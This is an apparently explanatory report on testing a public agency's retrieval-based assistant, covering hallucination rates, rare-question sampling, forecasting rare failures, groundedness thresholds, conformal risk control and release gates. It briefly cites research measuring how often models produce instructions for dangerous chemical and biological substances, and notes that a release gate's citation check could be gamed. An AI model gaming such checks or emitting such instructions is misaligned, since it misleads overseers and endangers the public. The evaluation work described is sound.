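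The disagreement is mostly about what search has to achieve. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of wrong or nonexistent references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. For Opus 4.5, unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs the models could not open, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Search helps much less when the model can't read the document it finds. The agency should check that its own assistant receives the passage containing the condition or exception, not just the top of the page.

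In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower ("fix this function") and gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

Since the follow-up questions depend on the earlier answers, two versions soon end up in different conversations, which is realistic but makes them harder to compare. The agency could also give both versions the same scripted opening with a planted error. For example, the assistant in the script says that it costs £13 to register a company online, and the user then asks what four companies would cost. A good answer corrects the fee to £100 and gives a total of £400. An answer of £52 shows that the version relied on the earlier mistake even though it had been given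 the correct page.

### Where to find rare questions

The agency's logs are the obvious place to start. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings, and software then groups the questions. Small groups, and questions that fit no group, are candidates for the rare set. Many will be typing errors, greetings or text pasted by accident. The method also misses rare questions that sound ordinary, so the question from the 17-year-old carer with a bursary will probably be grouped with thousands of others from carers. Another limitation is that logs contain nothing from people who never thought of asking.

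Staff can instead list the official pages with the fewest visits and look for questions about them. Calderon and colleagues used page views in this way. Fan and colleagues used citation counts for the research questions in *HalluHard*, choosing half the papers from those with 5 to 30 citations and half from those with over 1,000. This method finds obscure subjects but misses obscure details on popular pages. For example, the pension page may get a million visits, but few of them for the paragraph about people who worked abroad.

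A low retrieval score, meaning that even the best passage the search found was a poor match, points to questions that the pages don't answer or that people phrased unexpectedly. But the score depends on the incumbent's search software, so a candidate with different software may answer those questions well and do poorly on others that no one collected. This method also often misses questions with false premises, because a question about renewing a claim closely matches the page about making one.

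Caseworkers and independent advisers know which combinations of circumstances cause trouble, but the questions they write tend to be tidier than real ones, with the official name of every benefit and all the relevant facts. They also remember disputes better than simple cases. Fan and colleagues' legal questions are similar. Most came from an earlier study of legal research tools. A model wrote another 50 in the style of past bar exams, and a law student checked them.

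A model can also read an official page and write questions about it, which is by far the cheapest way to get thousands of them. People still have to check whether the reference answer is right and whether anyone would ask the question. The process favours questions that a page answers clearly. Calderon and colleagues started with 5,000 candidate facts, and automatic filters dropped any fact with a question that was ambiguous or had several answers, leaving about 2,200. People then rejected fewer than 2% of those. Such filters suit a study of recall, but members of the public often ask ambiguous questions, and the agency needs to know how its assistant handles them.

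Because the five methods miss different things, the agency should record where each question came from. If a candidate improves only on model-written questions, staff should find out why before concluding that it answers rare questions better.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose the candidate answers 300 randomly drawn rare questions without a mistake. An error rate of up to about 1% is still compatible with this result, because a model with a 1% error rate would have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agency receives 4,000 rare questions a day, so at a 1% error rate it would give 40 wrong answers a day. In general, after n questions and no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

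The upper limit on the error rate applies to the whole mix of questions sampled, not to each kind. If the 300 questions included 50 of each of the six kinds, the limit for questions with false premises alone would be about 6%. The limit is also valid only if the labels are right. If the judge catches only 80% of errors, no flags in 300 answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.25%.

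Some failures are too rare for any affordable random sample. One that occurs once in 10,000 questions has this chance of appearing at least once in 3,000:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ = 26%

This kind of question would come up about five times a day in live use. The agency would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and labelling them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

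### Oversampling with importance weights

If staff have some idea where a failure is likely to occur, they can sample more heavily there and correct for it afterwards. Importance weighting extends the correction for strata to cases where every question may have its own chance of selection:

weight = question's share of traffic / its share of the sampling plan

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed questions / number of questions sampled

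Suppose the failure occurs only among the 1% of questions with the lowest retrieval scores, and affects one in 100 of them, or one in 10,000 of all questions. The agency draws 3,000 questions from a month of logs, half from the lowest-scoring 1% and half from the rest. Each low-scoring question gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Staff can expect to find about 15 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 15 × 0.02/3,000, or one in 10,000. The chance of missing the failure is now negligible.

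A single failure in the other half of the sample would add 1.98/3,000 to the estimate, making it more than seven times as large. Even if none turns up, by the rule of three the failure rate in the traffic those 1,500 questions represent could still be as high as 0.2%, or 20 times the overall estimate. Oversampling is a good way to find and measure a failure that staff already suspect, but it gives weak assurance about the rest of the traffic.

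Questions written by caseworkers or a model have no known share of traffic. Nobody can calculate a weight for them, so they belong with the hard cases.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may answer a question correctly even though it had a substantial chance of getting it wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such cases to forecast failures too rare to appear in their tests. For each question, they estimated how often the model would produce the unwanted behaviour if asked it repeatedly. They then extrapolated from the riskiest questions in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment.

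The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of questions with a score above ψ, the theory implies that for high scores, under fairly general conditions,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The paper fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n questions should score near the value that 1/n of questions exceed, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints log n − b, which does not follow from its previous line.) Converting this score back gives the probability.

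When the riskiest question's failure probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has been multiplied by three quarters, so the forecast is 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for 10,000 questions and about 2% for 100,000. A test that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

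Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some forecasts missed by so much that the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

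*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory in a similar way to forecast the chance that at least one of n future questions will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share s of all questions exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula that gave 26% for a one-in-10,000 failure.

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that test questions and live questions come from the same distribution, so it can't account for a new benefit or a sudden change in what people ask. It also assumes that the test is large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail. When the line is fitted to only ten points, another random sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Very small probabilities also take many runs to measure, and the agency would have to run a single question tens of thousands of times to observe a one-in-10,000 failure.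 Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. If its vendor reveals such probabilities, an agency could do the same for a known error, such as "13" after "The online fee is £", but not for errors that nobody has thought of.

Factual errors may also follow a different pattern from harmful instructions. If an official page is missing or out of date, the assistant may get every question about it wrong, while its chance of error on neighbouring questions remains close to zero. Sampling those neighbouring questions would not show the risk gradually rising. Staff are more likely to find such a failure by checking the pages.

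## Choosing a groundedness threshold

However well the agency tests its assistant, some live answers will contain claims that the retrieved pages do not support. A program can check for such claims by giving each answer a groundedness score before anyone sees it, and the agency can withhold answers that score below a threshold. Staff can also run the program on thousands of test answers to compare the candidate with the incumbent. How strict a threshold of 0.9 is depends on how the program produces the score.

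### Scores from an entailment classifier

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that decides whether one text supports another. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), such methods treat the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The classifier in *MiniCheck* (2024) works in four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences and treats each one as a claim.
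2. The classifier reads one claim together with one retrieved document and returns a number from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported).
3. It does the same with each of the other documents, and the claim keeps its highest score.
4. The claim counts as supported if that score is above 0.5.

The claim "It costs £100 to register a company online" might score 0.97 against the current fee page and 0.02 against a page about company names. Its final score would be 0.97, the higher of the two.

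Keeping the highest score assumes that one document supports the whole claim. The 17-year-old carer with a bursary needs an answer that combines two pages, and a correct answer could score low against each page. *MiniCheck* suggests joining the documents into one text in such cases, though its own test sets did not require it.

Classifiers trained on ordinary entailment examples do poorly at this task. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to write training documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences read together, then to rewrite them with one of the two missing. Without this data, the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a classifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

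Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, offers a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which compares a summary with the search results it was based on. Vectara's documentation, *Hallucination Evaluation*, describes the score as a probability, so 0.95 suggests a 95% chance that the summary contains no hallucination.

### Scores from a prompted judge

The alternative is to give a large model the source, question and answer, and ask whether the source supports the answer. Google's FACTS Grounding test works this way. For its second version, Cheng and colleagues chose two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because a single judge may favour its own output. Each judge reads the whole answer and fails it if any claim that needs support has none in the document. The tested model's factuality score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the two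 judges.

Vague answers pass such a test easily, so the judges also check whether the answer meets the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this reply, but the reply counts as inaccurate because it gives no reasons.

Each judge gives a yes or no, but a threshold has to be set on a numeric score. The agency could run a judge ten times and take the share of passes, or ask it for a probability. It could also use a decision model, a newer kind of model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model asked to state its own probabilities. Gpt-6-sol was at least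 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. A threshold can't separate errors from correct decisions well when most of the errors have the same high confidence.

### From claim scores to an answer score

Scorers that work claim by claim need a rule for combining the results. Suppose two answers about company registration each make five claims:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
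|---|---|---|
| Claim scores | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Share of claims above 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the minimum and a threshold of 0.7, the agency would show B and withhold A. With the mean and a threshold of 0.8, it would show A and withhold B. With the share of supported claims and a threshold of 0.8, it would show both.

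If A's low-scoring claim is the postal fee, someone applying by post will send the wrong amount, even if the other four claims are sound. The minimum is therefore the natural choice for the agency, and the FACTS rule of failing an answer for one bad claim has the same effect. RAGAS, a widely cited evaluation tool, scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported. *GSAR* (2026) criticises RAGAS and similar methods for giving every supported claim equal weight, regardless of the kind of evidence behind it.

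Longer answers are more likely to be wrongly withheld under the minimum rule and wrongly released under the mean rule. If a scorer wrongly gives 3% of supported claims a low score, and these errors are independent, the minimum rule would withhold 11% of fully supported answers with four claims and 31% of those with twelve. Under the mean rule, the other claims dilute a real error. One claim at 0.10 among others at 0.95 gives a mean of 0.74 in a four-claim answer and 0.88 in a twelve-claim answer, so only the longer answer passes a threshold of 0.8.

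Splitting an answer into claims before scoring it does not reliably improve the scorer's accuracy. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same scorers on whole summaries and on separate claims. For the open version of HHEM 2.1, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.9% on meeting summaries. The FaithBench gain is probably inflated, because FaithBench's builders selected articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed about whole summaries. In *MiniCheck*, breaking sentences into smaller facts changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points and multiplied the cost by two to four.

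The best way to combine word-level scores into a sentence score can also depend on the model that wrote the answer. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) compared six ways of doing this for medical summaries. The maximum worked best for one model and the mean for another.

### How accurate the scorers are

Liu and colleagues tested their six judges on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked every claim that the source does not support. Three of the judges had almost identical balanced accuracy but made very different mistakes:

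| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported answers missed | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |

All three judges used the same cut-off, 0.5. If an agency withheld flagged answers, it would annoy many users if it used gpt-6-sol as the judge, and mislead more of them if it used pplx. Running the cheaper judge on the whole set cost 9 cents, compared with $10.97 for gpt-6-sol.

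Liu and colleagues also sent the leading decision model's least confident answers to a second decision model. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, with the best results when they sent 20% to 30% of the answers. They chose that share using the same answers on which they reported accuracy, but choosing it on separate answers lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a point.

RAGTruth contains answers from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a current model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. On FaithBench, whose summaries come from somewhat later models, the standard methods that Tamber and colleagues tried scored at most 69%. They reached 84% by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. An agency could do the same with little extra work, because its assistant draws on the same official pages every day and staff already keep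 a list of past errors.

The FACTS judges did no better on long answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. About 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge and prompt version | Raw accuracy | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second | 76% | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
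| GPT-5, second | 72% | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first | 81% | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the judges tested but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their two judges by a measure that weights the grounded and ungrounded classes equally, but even the stricter judge missed a third of the ungrounded answers.

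### Why a threshold does not carry over

Vectara suggests 0.5 as a starting point for HHEM, and *MiniCheck* uses 0.5 because it is the middle of the range. A threshold that suits one scorer may not suit another, or even a new version of the same one. Vectara's product announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, gives the example of a summary that names the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, although the short source text mentions neither. HHEM 1.0 scored the summary at 0.98, and HHEM 2.1 scored it at 0.26. A customer who kept a threshold of 0.8 would have shown the summary before the upgrade and withheld it afterwards.

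Prompted judges can change without an announcement. When Vectara measured GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth, their precision and recall were nearly the reverse of what an earlier paper had reported with the same prompt. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between, but it did not test that explanation, and it sells a competing product. The agency can avoid the risk by using a fixed version of the judge where the vendor offers one.

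A scorer's overconfidence depends more on the material it checks than on which scorer is used. In Liu and colleagues' tests of five decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in how far confidence exceeded accuracy, and the choice of model explained 15%. Of the five, gpt-6-luna was the most accurate at spotting fabricated facts, but on RAGTruth it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

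Some scorers are less sensitive to the threshold than others. *MiniCheck* reports that tuning the threshold separately for each dataset raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 points for its largest classifier and by 9.2 points for an older scorer, SummaC-CV. Many classifiers return scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes few decisions. An agency can check whether its scorer behaves this way by plotting the scores of a few hundred of its own answers.

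### Choosing a threshold by cost

The agency randomly samples 1,000 of the incumbent's answers from its traffic, and staff label each one as supported or unsupported by the pages the search returned. They find 100 unsupported answers. This 10% rate is far higher than the incumbent's 3.4% error rate because an unsupported claim can be true or unimportant.

The labels have to record whether the retrieved pages support an answer, not whether the answer agrees with a stored reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar mix-up, in which automatic comparisons with a reference answer are used as labels of factual correctness. This mostly produces false positives, meaning good answers labelled as hallucinations. Even careful people disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. Three members of the *MiniCheck* team labelled 80 claims separately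 and then agreed on final labels. Their individual labels matched the final ones 85% to 88% of the time. One passage said that a couple lived in Spean Bridge after their wedding, and the labellers had to decide whether it supported a claim that the couple had married there.

The scorer gives these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Unsupported, withheld | Unsupported, shown | Good, withheld | Total cost at 20 to 1 | Total cost at 5 to 1 |
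|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 818 | 218 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 63 | 463 | 163 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 8 | 225 | 385 | 265 |

The cost columns count each good answer withheld as 1 and each unsupported answer shown as either 20 or 5. At a threshold of 0.9 and a weight of 20, for example, the total is 8 × 20 + 225 = 385. Of the three thresholds, the highest gives the lowest total when the weight is 20, and 0.7 gives the lowest when it is 5.

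Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 stops 12 more unsupported answers but withholds 162 more good ones, or 13.5 good answers for each unsupported one. The agency should raise it only if it considers showing an unsupported answer more than 13.5 times as bad as withholding a good one. By the same calculation, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 is worthwhile if showing an unsupported answer is more than 2.25 times as bad. Staff therefore don't need to estimate the ratio exactly, since 0.7 is the best of the three thresholds for any ratio between 2.25 and 13.5.

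If the score were a true probability of support, the agency could calculate the threshold without a table. With a cost ratio of C, it would show an answer only when the probability exceeded C/(C + 1), which is 0.95 for a ratio of 20 and 0.83 for a ratio of 5. In the invented data, however, 162 of the 174 answers that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 were supported, or 93%. Scores in that range understate the probability of support, so the agency should not use 0.83 or 0.95 directly as its threshold.

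With a thousand labels, the choice of threshold is less certain than the totals suggest. At 20 to 1, 0.9 beats 0.7 by 78 points, but that advantage depends on just 12 unsupported answers. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 60 points in favour of 0.7 to about 216 in favour of 0.9. Labelling more of the answers that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 would narrow that range with the least extra work.

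The best threshold also depends on how often the assistant makes unsupported claims. If a candidate made half as many, and the scorer's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the totals at 20 to 1 would be about 267 for a threshold of 0.7 and 318 for 0.9. The lower threshold would then be better, because there would be fewer unsupported answers to catch and more good ones to lose.

The agency also has to decide what happens when it withholds an answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that responds to a low score by searching again, passing the request to a person, or saying that it lacks the information. At a threshold of 0.7, the agency would withhold 143 answers in every 1,000, or about 7,150 a day. At 0.9, it would withhold about 15,850 a day. If its advisers can take only 8,000 extra questions a day, the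 higher threshold is impractical unless a second search produces acceptable answers to many of the questions.

The share withheld is not the share unsupported, which staff can estimate only with the correction for judge error.

### Conformal risk control

If it is hard to agree how much each kind of error matters, the agency can set a limit instead, for example that the unsupported answers it shows may make up no more than 2% of all answers. A threshold of 0.7 just meets this limit on the labelled set, letting through 20 unsupported answers in 1,000. But staff would be choosing that threshold because it did well on those answers, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

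Conformal risk control, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, allows for this. The agency takes the lowest threshold for which

(n × observed risk + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of labelled answers and the observed risk is the share of all n that are unsupported and shown. The results are:

- at 0.5, (40 + 1)/1,001 = 4.1%
- at 0.7, (20 + 1)/1,001 = 2.1%
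- at 0.9, (8 + 1)/1,001 = 0.9%

So 0.7 just fails and 0.9 passes, but the agency could try thresholds in between. Any threshold that lets through 19 unsupported answers passes, at 20/1,001 or 1.998%, so a value slightly above 0.7 may be enough. With fewer than 49 labelled answers, no threshold can meet a 2% target, even if the scorer makes no mistakes, and the method withholds every answer.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled answers and the next live one could be shuffled into any order without changing the probabilities. Each of the n + 1 answers is then equally likely to be the new one, so the expected risk for the new answer equals the average over all of them. The new answer's outcome is unknown, so the formula treats it as unsupported and shown by adding 1. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the risk, which holds here because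 a withheld answer cannot mislead anyone.

The 2% is an average over many possible sets of labelled answers, and the agency has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a collection of medical images, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 10%. The average risk was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the risk exceeded the target in many splits. The 2% is also an average over all users. A risk of 1% for English questions and 51% for the 2% of questions in other languages would still average 2%.

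The exchangeability assumption is easily violated. The agency's evaluation set deliberately over-represents the smaller slices, so a threshold calibrated on it has no guarantee for live use. The assumption also fails if staff calibrate on conversations that users have flagged, if a new benefit changes what people ask, or if a different model writes the answers.

Users might care more about what share of the answers they see are unsupported. That share is 2.3% at a threshold of 0.7 and 1.2% at 0.9, but raising the threshold can also increase it. If a slightly higher threshold removed 50 good answers and no unsupported ones, the share would rise from 20 in 857 (2.3%) to 20 in 807 (2.5%). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by any amount when risk can rise in this way.

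*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two partial remedies that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed. Replacing each answer's loss with its worst value at any higher threshold preserves the guarantee but can make the method very cautious. Smoothing only the average loss is less cautious, but it guarantees the target only as the number of labelled answers grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose chosen threshold is stable, which roughly means that adding one labelled answer changes the result little. The share of all answers is easier to control, and the agency can report the share of shown answers beside it.

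### Removing claims instead of answers

Withholding a five-claim answer because one claim is wrong also discards four correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Staff first label every claim in a set of answers as right or wrong. For each answer, software finds the lowest score threshold that removes every wrong claim. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest of these thresholds and deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it. If the labelled and new answers are exchangeable, at least 90% of the trimmed answers will contain no wrong claim.

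Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4 on three kinds of task and kept most of the claims in each. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics. An answer with every claim removed counts as correct, so these figures are only useful alongside the share of claims kept.

If the software deletes the second half of "You pay £100 online, or £124 if you apply by post", the remaining claim is true but omits a condition, which the agency counts as a major error. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method so that the remaining claims also make sense together. That prevents an argument from losing a step it depends on, but it would not necessarily restore a missing exception. The agency would do better to delete only claims that no other claim qualifies,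 and otherwise to withhold the whole answer.

Claim removal relies on exchangeability too. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated the filter on claims from another source and found that it was not robust to the change. Some entailment-based scorers seemed robust, but they lost much of their power, which is roughly the ability to keep correct claims.

### What a high score can miss

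An answer that repeats the £13 fee from an outdated page will score close to 1 for groundedness. Răduță and colleagues point out that the model and the judge may both accept a wrong passage that sounds confident. Their system adds checks that use no language model, such as looking for each extracted amount in the source text. These checks would catch an invented fee but not the £13 fee, because it is on the page. They calculate the share of errors that escape by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Layers that check answers against the same outdated page don't fail independently, because they will all pass the same false answer.

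The retrieved pages can also be correct but insufficient. Suppose the search for the 17-year-old carer's question retrieves the main page about the carers' benefit but not the page about students. An answer that follows the main page is fully grounded but may still be wrong for someone with a bursary. A groundedness scorer can't detect the missing information because it only checks the answer against the retrieved pages.

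The agency needs a separate test of whether the retrieved pages are sufficient. A judge receives the question and the pages, without the answer, and decides whether the pages contain everything needed to answer the question. If they don't, the assistant should search again, ask for the missing detail or abstain, however high its answer scores. The test also helps staff diagnose wrong answers, which suggest a fault in the model if the pages were sufficient, and a fault in the search or a gap in the official guidance if they were not. The judge will make mistakes too, so staff have to label a sample of its decisions, including some on questions with exceptions on a second page.

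Citations also need a separate check. A scorer that keeps each claim's highest score across all retrieved pages will pass a claim about fees that cites the page about company names, as long as the fee page supports it. The claim is grounded, but a user who follows the link will find nothing about fees. Software can score each claim twice, once against the page it cites and once against all the pages, and flag any claim whose two scores differ widely.

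Judges seem fairly good at this narrower task. *FACTUM* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether sources supported what two small models had written, and two people labelled 100 of the same cases. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.68 between the judge and the people and 0.71 between the two people.

### One threshold for several languages

The *MiniCheck* classifiers were trained only on English data, and the team had no human-labelled set in other languages to test them on. HHEM supports 11 languages, but not Polish, Romanian or Somali. The tests in Vectara's announcement of HHEM 2.1 were all in English.

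The agency's scorer has to compare a Somali answer with an English page. If it scores correct answers lower just because they are in Somali, a threshold of 0.7 that withholds 7% of good answers in English might withhold 30% in Somali. Somali-speaking users would get fewer answers, but the agency's overall figures would hardly change. A scorer that works poorly in Somali could also pass unsupported answers because their numbers and official names match the page.

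Translating the Somali answer into English before scoring may help, though a translation error can make a supported claim look unsupported or hide an unsupported one. Setting a separate threshold for each language is more direct but requires labelled answers in each. With 200 labelled Somali answers, conformal risk control at a 2% target lets at most three unsupported ones pass the threshold, since (3 + 1)/201 is just under 2%. If the scorer is weak in Somali, meeting that limit may require withholding most answers, which is another reason to send Somali questions to staff.

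### When the candidate writes differently

A threshold that suits the incumbent model can fail for the candidate, even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose the incumbent makes four claims per answer and the agency scores each answer by its lowest-scoring claim. At a threshold of 0.7, the scorer withholds 7% of good answers, which corresponds to a false alarm on about 1.8% of good claims. If the candidate makes eight claims per answer and each is just as reliable, the scorer will withhold 13.5% of its good answers, or about 122 out of 900 instead of 63.

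Style can also inflate the scores. A candidate that copies phrases from the official pages may score higher than one that explains them in plain words, even when it attaches a phrase to the wrong benefit. More unsupported answers would then pass the same threshold.

Staff should therefore label a fresh random sample of the candidate's answers and choose its threshold again. The threshold is part of the version under test, so to compare versions fairly, staff should run each one with the threshold it would have in live use. They should count both the unsupported answers users would see and the good answers users would lose.

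Staff can reuse the original 1,000 labelled answers to check the scorer whenever the vendor updates it. Rescoring them takes minutes and needs no new labelling. Any change in the scores must come from the scorer, because the answers and the pages are the same.

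## Writing the pass/fail rule

Once the agency has chosen a threshold for each version, it can run the incumbent and the candidate on the evaluation set and count the wrong answers. Staff should write the release gate before they see those counts, because after months of work on a candidate, a team can easily persuade itself that a poor result on rare questions was bad luck.

### Pass marks and comparisons with the incumbent

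A gate can require a fixed pass mark, such as no more than 5% wrong answers overall, or compare the candidate with the incumbent. A pass mark is easy to explain to the public, and it is the only option for a first release, when there is no incumbent. But a candidate with an error rate of 4.9% would pass even though it would give 750 more wrong answers a day than the incumbent. Like the floor for groups of users, a pass mark can also block a candidate that improves on a poor incumbent.

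Comparing the new version with the current one addresses the choice the agency faces. Both versions answer the same questions, so a hard question or a faulty reference tends to affect both. But a poor current version sets a low standard, and small losses add up. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) warn in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that a series of tolerable declines can end far below the original model. If each of four releases added 1.5 points to the error rate in other languages, each could be within a 2-point margin, but the rate would rise from 20% to 26%. They suggest comparing every release with one fixed older version or keeping a running total of the losses.

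A pass mark in each slice would stop the decline, so the agency has good reason to use both, just as with the floor and the "no worsening" rule.

### A gate made of five pass marks

In March 2026, Maiorano reported on a gate for a marketing assistant that was still in internal testing. It used pass marks alone:

| Measure | Pass mark | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
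| Follow-up questions where the assistant kept the context | at least 90% | always 100% |
| Response time that 95% of tests stay within | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with a citation, where the question needs one | at least 80% | 50% to 100% |

A build that met every mark went forward. One that fell below 70% of any mark was rejected, and any other build went to the engineers. Of the 38 runs, the first two failed and the other 36 passed. Both failed builds had completed every test without a detected fault, but only half of their answers that needed a citation had one.

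Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures left out (an ablation). Without the citation measure, both bad builds would have passed, while dropping the safety measure changed no decisions. The citation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the citation score marked those builds as bad, so leaving it out was bound to let them through.

The citation measure also checks only that a citation is present, not that the source supports the claim. An answer giving the £13 fee with a link to any page would count as a success. Maiorano acknowledges that a system could game this measure.

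To check the gate, a judge and two people assessed 60 of the assistant's answers, 20 that had failed the automated checks and 40 that had passed. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the checks was 0.13, little better than chance. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 failures, nine of which had failed only for being slow. That disagreement is harmless, because slowness doesn't show in the text. But the judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off early. The two people's agreement with the checks was also low (0.17 and 0.00), though they did not agree very well with each other either (0.36). An agency using a gate like this would know that its assistant answered quickly and cited something, but not whether its answers were right.

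### Error bars on a pass mark

Even an accuracy score can mislead if the gate doesn't account for chance. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that came out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. It was published by Langfuse, whose software the gate runs on. A Claude Sonnet model scored 81.3% on the 150 questions of FinanceBench, a test based on company filings, and failed because the pass mark was 85%.

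The model got 122 answers right and needed six more to pass. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 87%, so its true accuracy could be above or below the 85% pass mark. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would fail this test about half the time. The gate compares only the average with the pass mark, so the width of the interval doesn't affect the result.

Failing the model may still have been right, because a wrong figure sent to a client is a reportable incident, as De Jesus explains. A bank that wants proof of 85% accuracy should then require the lower end of the interval to reach 85%, which on 150 questions takes 137 correct answers, or 91%. The scoring also needs review because it accepts any number within 5% of the reference, so on the agency's questions it would accept £104 for a fee of £100.

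*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the reasoning behind such intervals. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and the standard error measures how much the score would vary from one draw to another.

The usual formula for the 95% margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, wrongly implying certainty. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, used for the FinanceBench figures above, or a Bayesian interval. Both are as easy to calculate as the usual one.

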